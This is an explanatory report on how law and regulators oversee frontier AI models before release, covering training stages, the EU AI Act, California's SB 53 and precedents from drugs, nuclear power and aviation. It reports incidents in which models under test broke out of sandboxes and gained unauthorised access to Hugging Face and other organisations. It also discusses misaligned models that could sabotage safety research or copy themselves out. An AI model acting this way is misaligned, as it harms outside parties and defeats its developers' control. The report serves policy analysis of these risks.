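# Oversight of AI models before release: what existing law covers and what it leaves out

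## What happens to an AI model before it is released?

Oversight of AI models before release consists of the laws, regulators and outside checks that apply to a model while it is still inside the company that builds it. An AI model is a program that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written instructions. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that set how strongly its internal parts affect one another. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Release means making the model available to anyone outside the company.

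A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. They rarely offer a new model to customers straight away. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which the strongest systems first run inside the company for weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview running from 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. The wait has generally become shorter since GPT-4, but unreleased models may be far more capable than the ones the public can use. Business Today, in *'Stop training new models'*, relayed an Axios report that this is the case at OpenAI and Anthropic.

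### Six stages

Developers start by collecting text, images and audio, much of it from the internet, then clean and filter it. No model exists yet, and only staff and hired data workers handle the material. Some choices at this stage already affect safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, filtering can remove duplicates, private information and examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

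Next comes pre-training, the first and largest training stage. The model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers rent those chips, so the run may take place in another company's data centre, but mainly the developer's own engineers and researchers work with the model at this stage. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to behave.

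Post-training shapes that behaviour and extends what the model can do. Developers train the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and is rewarded for passing a test or giving an answer that human raters prefer. Raters and data labellers can therefore come into contact with the model too. Much of this training now involves actions as well as text, because developers want agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which are closed computer environments meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside them.

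Researchers disagree about which kind of training matters more. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that pre-training creates a model's abilities and that later techniques draw them out. His evidence is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text; lower is better. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Below 0.8, the company saw powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge, and nobody could have known beforehand that they would appear at that level. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure leaves out at least half of what matters. OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so he concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from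 post-training. The two claims are compatible, because a base model can have an ability that nobody manages to use until later training brings it out. An overseer who examined only one stage would therefore miss part of how the model came by its abilities.

In the evaluation stage, developers test what the model can do and how it behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a public account of the model's tests, covers areas including help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI research and resistance to misuse. Some tests need a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safety training, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Developers also invite outsiders to test the model for the first time at this stage. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch.

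During internal use, employees put the model to practical work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The model usually gains access to more systems at this point. OpenAI's staff can connect models to the internet, to the messaging service Slack, to code and to internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that employees may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions, and that the model may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Customers do not get this kind of access. Developers have a strong commercial motive to use models internally. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are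 a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a company that automates their work first can pull further ahead.

Release can be broad or narrow. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive security work instead of making it generally available. European and American laws also differ on when a model legally counts as released. Once a model is released, users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors can observe it. Kwon and Casper stress that when a model is used only internally, outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose.

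In practice these stages overlap. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. Anthropic checked two partly trained snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 as well as the final one, as Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic staff also used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, according to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. A model in the fifth stage, internal use, may also be writing training data for the first stage of the next model.

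OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves on to internal use, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a section on a review before internal deployment. A review like this gives regulators a date they can tie a rule to. But Kwon and Casper argue that staff can come to rely on an experimental internal system every day without any single moment of deployment, and that they can go on retraining it, connecting it to new tools and splitting it into variants afterwards. A one-time review may therefore be out of date within a month.

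### How harm can arise before release

Testing an AI model privately can endanger outsiders, which private product tests normally don't. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the AI case to a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight and hits people on the ground.

Theft is the simplest route. Someone who copies the weights takes the model out of the developer's control, can train away its safety behaviour, and doesn't have to accept later fixes. Delaney and colleagues doubt that an internal model is easier for an outside hacker to steal than a released one, and think it might be harder. They worry more about employees and contractors with access, possibly working with a foreign government or a criminal group. The risk begins during pre-training, since usable weights exist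 well before the model is a product. Anthropic moved the start of its next pre-training run from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect weights better, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

An employee can also do damage without stealing anything. Helpful-only versions comply with requests that the public version would refuse. Delaney and colleagues list weapons development and large cyberattacks among the possible misuses. Kwon and Casper note that the users are known employees in an environment the company controls, which makes looser safeguards easier to accept. This is a reasonable defense for companies, but it depends on how well a company vets its staff and logs what they do, which outsiders usually cannot check.

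The model itself may also act outside the environment its developer set up for it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its own models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The risk also exists in everyday work, though Anthropic judged that the further cases it described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) had minimal real-world impact.

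The slowest kind of harm comes through the next model, which the current one may help to build. Anthropic says that Claude writes over 80% of the company's code, and OpenAI says that its latest models had meaningful design input from AI, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) or a compromised model (one that somebody has tampered with) could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt a successor's training data. Delaney and colleagues analyse only deliberate or goal-directed behaviour of this sort, not honest errors. But an honest error in a test or a dataset can also affect the successor, and staff may not find it until that model is already in use.

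### Duty, visibility and the power to stop

Any rule said to cover these stages can be judged by whether it imposes a duty on the developer, whether it lets someone outside the company see what happens, and whether it lets an outsider stop the work. A rule can do any one of these without the other two.

A duty to report may achieve little on its own. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that the state does not receive the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify the summaries. Transformer reported that even the governor could not compel a company to act on the contents of a summary.

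A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the US Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because the department would need certain facts to establish its authority over a purely internal model and could obtain them only by using that authority.

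A company can also disclose information about its models without any duty to do so. OpenAI chose to publish its perplexity figures and can choose to stop. Companies can also halt work voluntarily. After an incident in September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. The company decided when the halt began and ended.

### An example model

We can use an invented case to compare laws date by date. A developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and staff in California, New York and Dublin. The revenue matters because some American duties apply only to large developers, and the offices matter because whether a law applies may depend on where a company builds or operates a model. The developer starts pre-training a model on 1 January, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) spread evenly over 90 days.

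That length is realistic. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 chips, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The same article gives an analyst's estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 newer chips running for about three months. By the same ratio, the example run would need at least 60,000 of those chips.

Lawmakers use the FLOP total as a threshold for coverage. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, its legal category for the most capable models. SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP, as Delaney and colleagues note. A developer can forecast and count its computation long before anyone can test the finished model, which makes the total convenient for a law that has to apply early.

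The example run performs 3 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, or about 3.33 × 10^24 FLOP a day. It reaches 10^25 FLOP after 3 days and 10^26 after 30.

| Date | What happens | Pre-training compute so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Pre-training begins | 0 |
| 3 January, end of day | The run reaches the EU threshold | 10^25 FLOP |
| 30 January, end of day | The run reaches the SB 53 threshold | 10^26 FLOP |
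| 31 March | Pre-training ends | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| April and May | Post-training and evaluation | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 June | Internal use begins | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 December | The developer releases the model | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |

The model has therefore crossed both thresholds by the time a third of its pre-training is done, ten months before any customer can use it. Six months of internal use is long by recent standards, though it matches the period for GPT-4.

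A threshold measures how much computation went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, according to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, cited by Transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computation while a model is in use. In the example, the table's last column stops changing on 31 March, but the model may keep getting more capable through April and May, and it gains access to the company's own systems in June.

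The developer also makes a second version of the model for its own staff and never releases it, so a duty that begins at release never applies to that version. Companies already have reasons to keep a version in-house, and Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since releasing them would also help competitors.

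## Why do most AI rules begin at release?

Most AI rules begin at release for two reasons. European lawmakers took their basic concepts from the law on ordinary products, which applies when a product goes on sale. Many American politicians have chosen to regulate how people use AI and to leave its development to the companies.

### What product law assumes

The EU wrote its AI Act as part of the New Legislative Framework, a common structure for product-safety rules that also covers goods such as lifts and machinery. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), terms in the Act such as "placing on the market" and "provider" get their legal meaning from that framework.

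The European Commission explains those terms in its Blue Guide (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). It calls market entry the "most decisive point in time" for applying product rules. A product enters the market when its manufacturer or importer first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU. The manufacturer must have finished making it, and must transfer, or offer to transfer, some right over it to somebody else. A contract for a machine that hasn't been built doesn't count.、Goods in the manufacturer's stock, pre-production units handed over for testing and, in most cases, products made for the manufacturer's own use don't count either.

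Product law does affect work done before release. By the time a product enters the market, its manufacturer must have designed it to meet the rules, assessed its risks and compiled a technical file. But a company that never supplies the product to anyone doesn't face this deadline.

Starting rules at release is reasonable for a kettle. A faulty one may injure an engineer during testing, but most of the people at risk are its future buyers. According to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), safety tests before sale are standard where the main risk is to the consumer, as with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. In Kwon and Casper's account, AI regulation inherited three assumptions from this approach: development is separate from use, harm comes from use outside the company, and duties start when the product enters the market. These assumptions fit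 frontier models poorly, because staff use a model while they are still training it, and it can reach other companies' systems before it has any customers.

The framework also assumed that each product has a specific purpose. General-purpose models could therefore have fallen outside the AI Act, as *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) recounts, so lawmakers had to add new provisions after the first proposal of April 2021.

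Product law can apply to goods that never go on sale. Some EU laws also apply from "putting into service", the first use of a product for its intended purpose. The Blue Guide lists machinery, measuring instruments and civil explosives among the fields where the rules cover products that manufacturers make for their own use. The AI Act has a similar rule, but its scope is untested for internal models. The scope of such rules is not entirely clear for physical goods either. The law firm Cooley (2022) pointed out that the Blue Guide's treatment of employees appears to conflict with its exemption for own use.

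The American emphasis on release has a different origin. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years, while leaving them free to regulate deployment. Two days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government early access to models, for up to 30 days before wider release. *Free to Build*, from the newsletter aicentral (2026), interpreted both as the same decision to regulate the use of AI and leave its construction to the builders. This slightly oversimplifies the bill, which would also impose binding requirements on large frontier developers and fund federal work on model evaluations. Still, the politicians behind these texts discussed development directly and deliberately protected it.

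### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with laws in California and New York and a federal bill, and found three gaps that recur in some form in all of them. Their evidence is the wording of the texts, so it shows how a developer could avoid oversight but not that any developer has done so.

One gap is unclear scope. A law may exempt research without defining where research ends, define deployment as outside access only, or let the company set its own risk thresholds. For example, a company can describe a model that writes code for its successor as a research project, even though its engineers depend on the model every day. The model is exempt if the law goes by the company's description, but probably covered if the law goes by what the model does.

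Another gap is that assessments go out of date. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January. Throughout February, staff fine-tune it daily (train it further on new data), connect it to more tools and change the workflows it belongs to. By March it may have substantially different abilities. The company still has nothing to disclose if its own criteria treat each change as immaterial.

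Suppose, for example, that the model scores 50 out of 100 on a hacking test in January. The company's policy requires a new assessment after any change that raises the score by more than 5%, and each day's work in February raises it by 1%. After 28 days the score is 50 × 1.01^28, or about 66. The model has improved by 32%, but no single change raised the score by more than 1%. If the company had compared each new version with the one it assessed in January, the model would have passed the limit on 5 February. The effect of a rule about "material" changes therefore depends heavily on which version the company uses for comparison, and companies usually choose that themselves. By the time a quarterly report fell due at the end of March, staff would have been using the stronger model for weeks.

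Developers also change released models, but they have a reason to do so in distinct versions, because customers build software around a model and want it to stay the same. Kwon and Casper argue that developers don't face this pressure with internal systems. Staff may also link several models together, which can produce behaviour that none of them showed when the company tested them separately.

Regulators also lack information about internal models, which can stop them from using powers they already have. A regulator normally establishes that it has jurisdiction over an activity before it demands documents, checks compliance and enforces the law. For an internal model, jurisdiction may depend on how much computation went into training, what the model can do and what staff use it for. The company holds these facts, so the regulator can't establish jurisdiction and move on to demanding documents.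 The Department of Energy would face this problem under the proposed federal law.

In the example from the previous section, the developer's run passes 10^26 FLOP on 30 January. An agency whose powers begin at that threshold couldn't tell from outside that the run had passed it. If the company then kept the model for its own use, the agency might never find out unless an employee came forward. Kwon and Casper think a company could operate a highly capable internal system this way for years.

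This argument applies more to individual models than to companies. Only a few companies can afford a run of this size, and regulators already know most of their names. New York has adopted a duty to register, which helps to identify any others. But a register of companies doesn't show which models each is running or how capable those models are.

### Industries where oversight starts earlier

In several older industries, a company needs permission long before it sells anything. This avoids much of the information problem, because the company must identify itself and submit evidence to get permission.

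A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application contains results from animal studies, a description of how the company makes the drug and detailed plans for the trial, according to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*. Under FDA regulations, the trial can begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold, or sooner if the agency agrees. Reviewers use that time to check that the trial won't expose participants to unreasonable risk, as the FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?* explains.

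The agency can also stop a trial that has already started by ordering a clinical hold. The company then can't give the drug to new subjects, and patients already taking it must normally stop. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a hold, which include unreasonable risk of injury and unqualified investigators. Having too little information to judge the risk is also a ground, so a company can't keep a trial going by withholding evidence. A division director typically makes the decision and can issue the order by telephone. The company must then answer every deficiency in writing and can't resume until the agency gives notice. If the trials succeed, the company needs a separate FDA approval to sell the drug.

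The drug system is a better precedent for internal use than for training. A drug company files its application when it is ready to move from the laboratory to people, and an AI company takes a similar step when it first gives a model to its staff. Training is more like the earlier period, when the drug company is still making the compound and testing it on animals. Before pre-training, the model doesn't exist yet, so a regulator would have no equivalent of animal data and would have to rely on forecasts and smaller models. Consent also differs, because people in a drug trial have normally agreed to take part and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to be part of OpenAI's tests.

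Nuclear oversight starts before construction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed most of the country's reactors in two steps, first a construction permit and then an operating licence. It has also offered a combined licence since 1989, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. Before construction, NRC reviewers assess whether the company's documents give reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. The process includes a hearing. The company finalises the design during construction and applies for permission to operate.

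Each plant also has at least two resident NRC inspectors, who visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks and watch staff at work every day. Specialists from NRC offices, including specialists in construction, carry out another 10 to 25 routine inspections per plant each year. Inspectors notify the operator of any significant safety issue, and the NRC considers enforcement action if the problem is serious enough. The commission can also prevent work from starting, since a company can't build without the permit or operate without the licence.

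Nuclear licensing is the closest precedent for oversight of pre-training, because a company needs permission to start building a reactor and inspectors work on site. But engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from its design, while nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its training plan. A reactor also takes years to build, whereas the example model finishes pre-training in 90 days, so a review on the nuclear timetable could outlast the training. And someone could copy a model and take it off site, which is impossible with a reactor.

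Aviation regulators address the test-flight danger in Steven Adler's comparison. In the United States, a prototype of a new design needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before it can fly. The applicant describes the aircraft, the purpose of the flights and the area they will use, and the agency sets operating limits. Test flights must take place over open water or thinly populated land with light air traffic. The agency can suspend or revoke the certificate.

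AI developers use sandboxes, as test pilots use empty airspace, so that few people are nearby if something goes wrong. But distance protects people from a falling aircraft whatever the cause, while a sandbox protects them only as long as the model does not escape. The comparison helps with evaluation and internal use but is little help with pre-training, because an experimental certificate covers flying an aircraft, not building it.

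### The case for waiting until release

Freedom of research is one good reason to leave development alone. The EU excluded much research and development from the AI Act to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act Explorer. Most training runs are small, and many take place in universities. Requiring approval for every run would delay much harmless work to catch a few dangerous projects. The exclusion doesn't satisfy everyone. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) considers changes to the law, and ways of interpreting it, that could ease the difficulties it creates for machine-learning research.

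Release also increases the number of people who can misuse a model. Its users are no longer just employees, whom the company knows and can dismiss, but may include millions of strangers, some of whom want help with a crime. METR accepts that a system centred on testing before release makes sense if most of the danger comes from malicious users or mass adoption, and thinks such tests are probably necessary in any case.

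A law needs a clear starting point too, and release provides one because the company announces it and customers can see it. Training is less clear-cut, since developers carry out trial runs, restart failed ones and return to old models to train them further. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that an exemption for research can burden legitimate work if it is too narrow and create loopholes if it is too broad.

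Earlier oversight would also require companies to share more of their secrets. Companies invest heavily in training and evaluation methods, which competitors might learn about through a security breach at the regulator or a request under a transparency law. If the regulator held copies of the weights, they could be stolen from there as well as from the company. Protecting this material requires expensive secure buildings and expert staff, who are already overstretched. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that the pace of development and the soaring cost of computation were putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models. An agency that had to examine every stage of development might have too little time left for the finished model.

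These arguments are strongest where a model's customers are the main source of danger, and much weaker where the main danger is theft. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, and employees by ending internal use. But METR points out that ending a training run doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the company still has the weights. In the example, a duty that started at release would leave the finished base model without legally required protection for eight months.

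Rules that begin at release also come too late to prevent misuse by staff, who in the example have already had the model for six months. They would not have protected Hugging Face either, because the break-in happened during safety testing, as Axios noted. Few people had access to the models, but the harm reached others outside that group. A law that only required more tests before release would have led to more of this testing without making it any safer.

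Release-based rules work better against harm that passes from one model to the next, because a regulator can examine the new model before the public gets it, though the earlier model may have helped write the tests.

The objection about freedom of research is much weaker if a rule covers only the largest runs, which few universities could afford. Society also already limits some research, and METR gives the examples of dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where developers have to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results. A clear starting point is harder to find for internal use than for pre-training, where a developer can count the computation. On trade secrets, Kwon and Casper point to banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, where regulators check confidential information without publishing it.

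Cost is a harder objection to answer. Strong protection for an internal model can include keeping it on computers with no internet connection, strictly limiting access, and monitoring employees. These measures cost money and slow work, and Kwon and Casper argue that competition pushes companies to accept greater security risks instead. A common rule would delay every company it covered by a similar amount, so careful companies would lose less ground to their rivals, but it wouldn't slow companies outside its jurisdiction.

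## What does European law require before a model reaches the market?

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable models, and several of those duties start on the first day of pre-training. They clearly apply if the developer later offers the model in the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

The Act is binding law. Its chapter on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the chapter. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

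Much of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. A developer can sign the Code to show that it complies with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

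### What counts as reaching the market

The Act treats models and systems separately. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or software tools. GPT-4 is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is a system.

Placing a model or system on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either to somebody else or for the supplier's own use in the Union. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that do either with a system, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. On a literal reading, a developer can therefore use its own model internally without triggering the rules for models.

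Under Recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". However, the duties don't apply if the model is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights.

The Act also has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service.

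It is unclear whether Article 2(6) excludes a model that automates AI research. A recital contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, but not a model that staff use to improve the company's training methods. Kwon and Casper agree that speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify.

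Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has weaknesses. Scale is a poor test because some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous. Purpose is also a poor test if today's basic research becomes part of next year's product. A company could point instead to the EU's data-protection law, whose recitals interpret scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work.

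### Does the Act cover internal use?

Pistillo argues in detail that the EU AI Act usually covers models that a company uses internally. Staff rarely use a model on its own, because it needs access to code, tools and computers to be useful, and connecting it to these makes it part of a system. When employees in the EU start using that system, the company has put it into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, the model inside it then counts as placed on the market, so the duties for models apply. Kwon and Casper reason the same way and conclude that the Act would cover most models in regular internal use.

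Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would then apply to an internal system built on a narrow, specialised model but not to one built on a more capable general-purpose model, which could do more damage.

The argument depends on some link to the EU, which the Dublin staff provide in the example. A company that let only its Californian staff use the model would have a better chance of staying outside the Act. The Act might still apply, though, because it also covers systems abroad if someone uses their output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a research system that runs overseas and produces results for European employees.

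Other lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market, not to those in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. They have good arguments from the text. Article 2 doesn't mention putting models into service, and Article 2(8) excludes testing before market placement. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market.

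The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that placing a model on the market includes using it internally if that use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. Punto Informatico reported that a Commission official said in October 2026 that the Commission wouldn't enforce the rules during testing. The official added that the AI Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

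A main weakness of Pistillo's argument is that it relies on Recital 97. Recitals help to interpret a law's articles but can't override them. Pistillo makes this point himself about another recital, and a court could apply it to Recital 97 too.

The exception for internal processes is probably the bigger problem. Using a model to repair software that customers rely on looks essential to a product, but if staff use it only for experiments on a successor that may never go on sale, the company can argue that the work isn't essential. Whether the Act applies may therefore depend on how employees use the model, which the Commission can't observe.

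The official's position is harder to derive from the text. A model that breaks out of a sandbox has affected outsiders, but nobody has supplied it to them. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which may help the Commission, but it is doubtful that an accidental escape counts as such a test.

### Duties that begin with pre-training

Under the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) states that the duties for general-purpose models apply from that point through every later phase. This seems to contradict Recital 97, under which the duties apply once a company places the model on the market.

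The two are consistent if the duties depend on the developer's plans. Only a company that intends to offer a model in the EU would then have to manage the model's risks from the start of pre-training. The European Commission describes the duty to notify in this way, as applying to models that developers are going to place on the EU market. But companies change their plans, and if a developer cancels a release after a year of work, it is unclear whether the duties ever applied to that model.

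The developer of a model with systemic risk must first notify the Commission, within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. The count includes computation used to generate artificial training data, even data the developer later discards, but leaves out failed experiments and evaluations. Developers' estimates must be accurate to within 30%. A developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite passing the threshold, for example by submitting benchmark results, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

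The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle. Companies that sign the Code commit to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they wrote themselves. This is the closest European law comes to a rule for stopping a training run.

The duty to protect the weights also applies during training. Signatories must set a security goal that covers at least criminals and other non-state attackers, as well as insiders. Kodama and Chen note that, under the Code, a model that tries to copy itself out of the company counts as an insider threat. A company may tighten protection as a model nears completion.

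Signatories should also have qualified outsiders evaluate each new frontier model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. Evaluators may also need access to the model's internal calculations and a helpful-only version, if the company can provide these securely.

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code sets deadlines that depend on the harm:

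| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

If the problem continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures. Kwon and Casper read this duty as applying throughout a model's lifecycle, even if the company never releases it. But every category in the table describes an actual harm or breach, so the company doesn't have to report a near miss, such as when staff catch a model just before it leaves its sandbox.

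### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office gets relatively little detail about a particular model before release. The notification contains the developer's estimate of the training computation and an explanation of how the developer made it. Signatories also have a Safety and Security Framework, which describes in general terms how the company manages risk. Kwon and Casper identify this framework as the main document that regulators receive about purely internal models.

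The company must put the evaluation results and a detailed description of the model's abilities in a separate Model Report, due when it places the model on the market. The report must also explain how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and describe at a high level how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The AI Office would find this information very useful while the company is using the model only internally, but may not receive it until that stage is over.

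Kwon and Casper assume that a model that stays inside the company never needs a Model Report. This is hard to reconcile with their view that building a model into an internal system can count as placing it on the market. If it counts under the Act, it should presumably count under the Code too, and the report would be due when staff start using the model.

Developers must also keep technical documentation on how they trained the model, including the data, computation and energy they used. The AI Office can ask for this documentation but doesn't receive it automatically.

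Companies make several of the most important judgements themselves. Under the Code, they define their own risk tiers (the levels of danger at which they take further precautions) and decide how much risk is acceptable. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could classify its own offices as a low-risk environment and apply weaker safeguards there.

Companies also decide when an assessment is out of date. The Code requires them to update a Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" their case that the model is safe. It gives examples of such changes, including access to additional tools and more computation while the model is in use. But the company judges whether a change is serious enough, so a series of small changes can still go unassessed.

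### The AI Office's powers and first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, require developers to reduce risks, order a recall and impose fines. When it demands information, it must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn the company that it may be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

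The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. These powers still took effect on the date the Commission had announced a year earlier. The amendment evidently didn't settle the argument about scope, since lawyers and the Commission still disagreed in October about models in testing.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In one group of requests, the Office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent another group to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data. Neither group focused on models in training.

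The incidents of the summer drew the Commission's attention to unreleased models. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Euronews report, linked the requests to the incidents and added that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, called the step an investigation and noted that lawyers contested the Act's reach.

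However, the requests Virkkunen described closely match those from August. The AI Office seems to have sent the two companies more specific questions only on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said that companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

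Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and said that the Commission could also open investigations. She has also defended the Act by saying that its rules cover the whole lifecycle of a model, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported. That is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing. The duties may exist throughout the lifecycle even if the Commission doesn't enforce them until something goes wrong, but companies then have less reason to be careful before that point.

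### The example model in Europe

Suppose the developer in the example plans to sell its model in the EU and has signed the Code, and the year is 2027, when the Commission can use all its powers. The planned run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is 30 times the EU threshold. Even if the developer's estimate were 30% too high, the true figure would be about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 23 times the threshold. The developer therefore can't claim that the model passed the threshold unexpectedly on 3 January.

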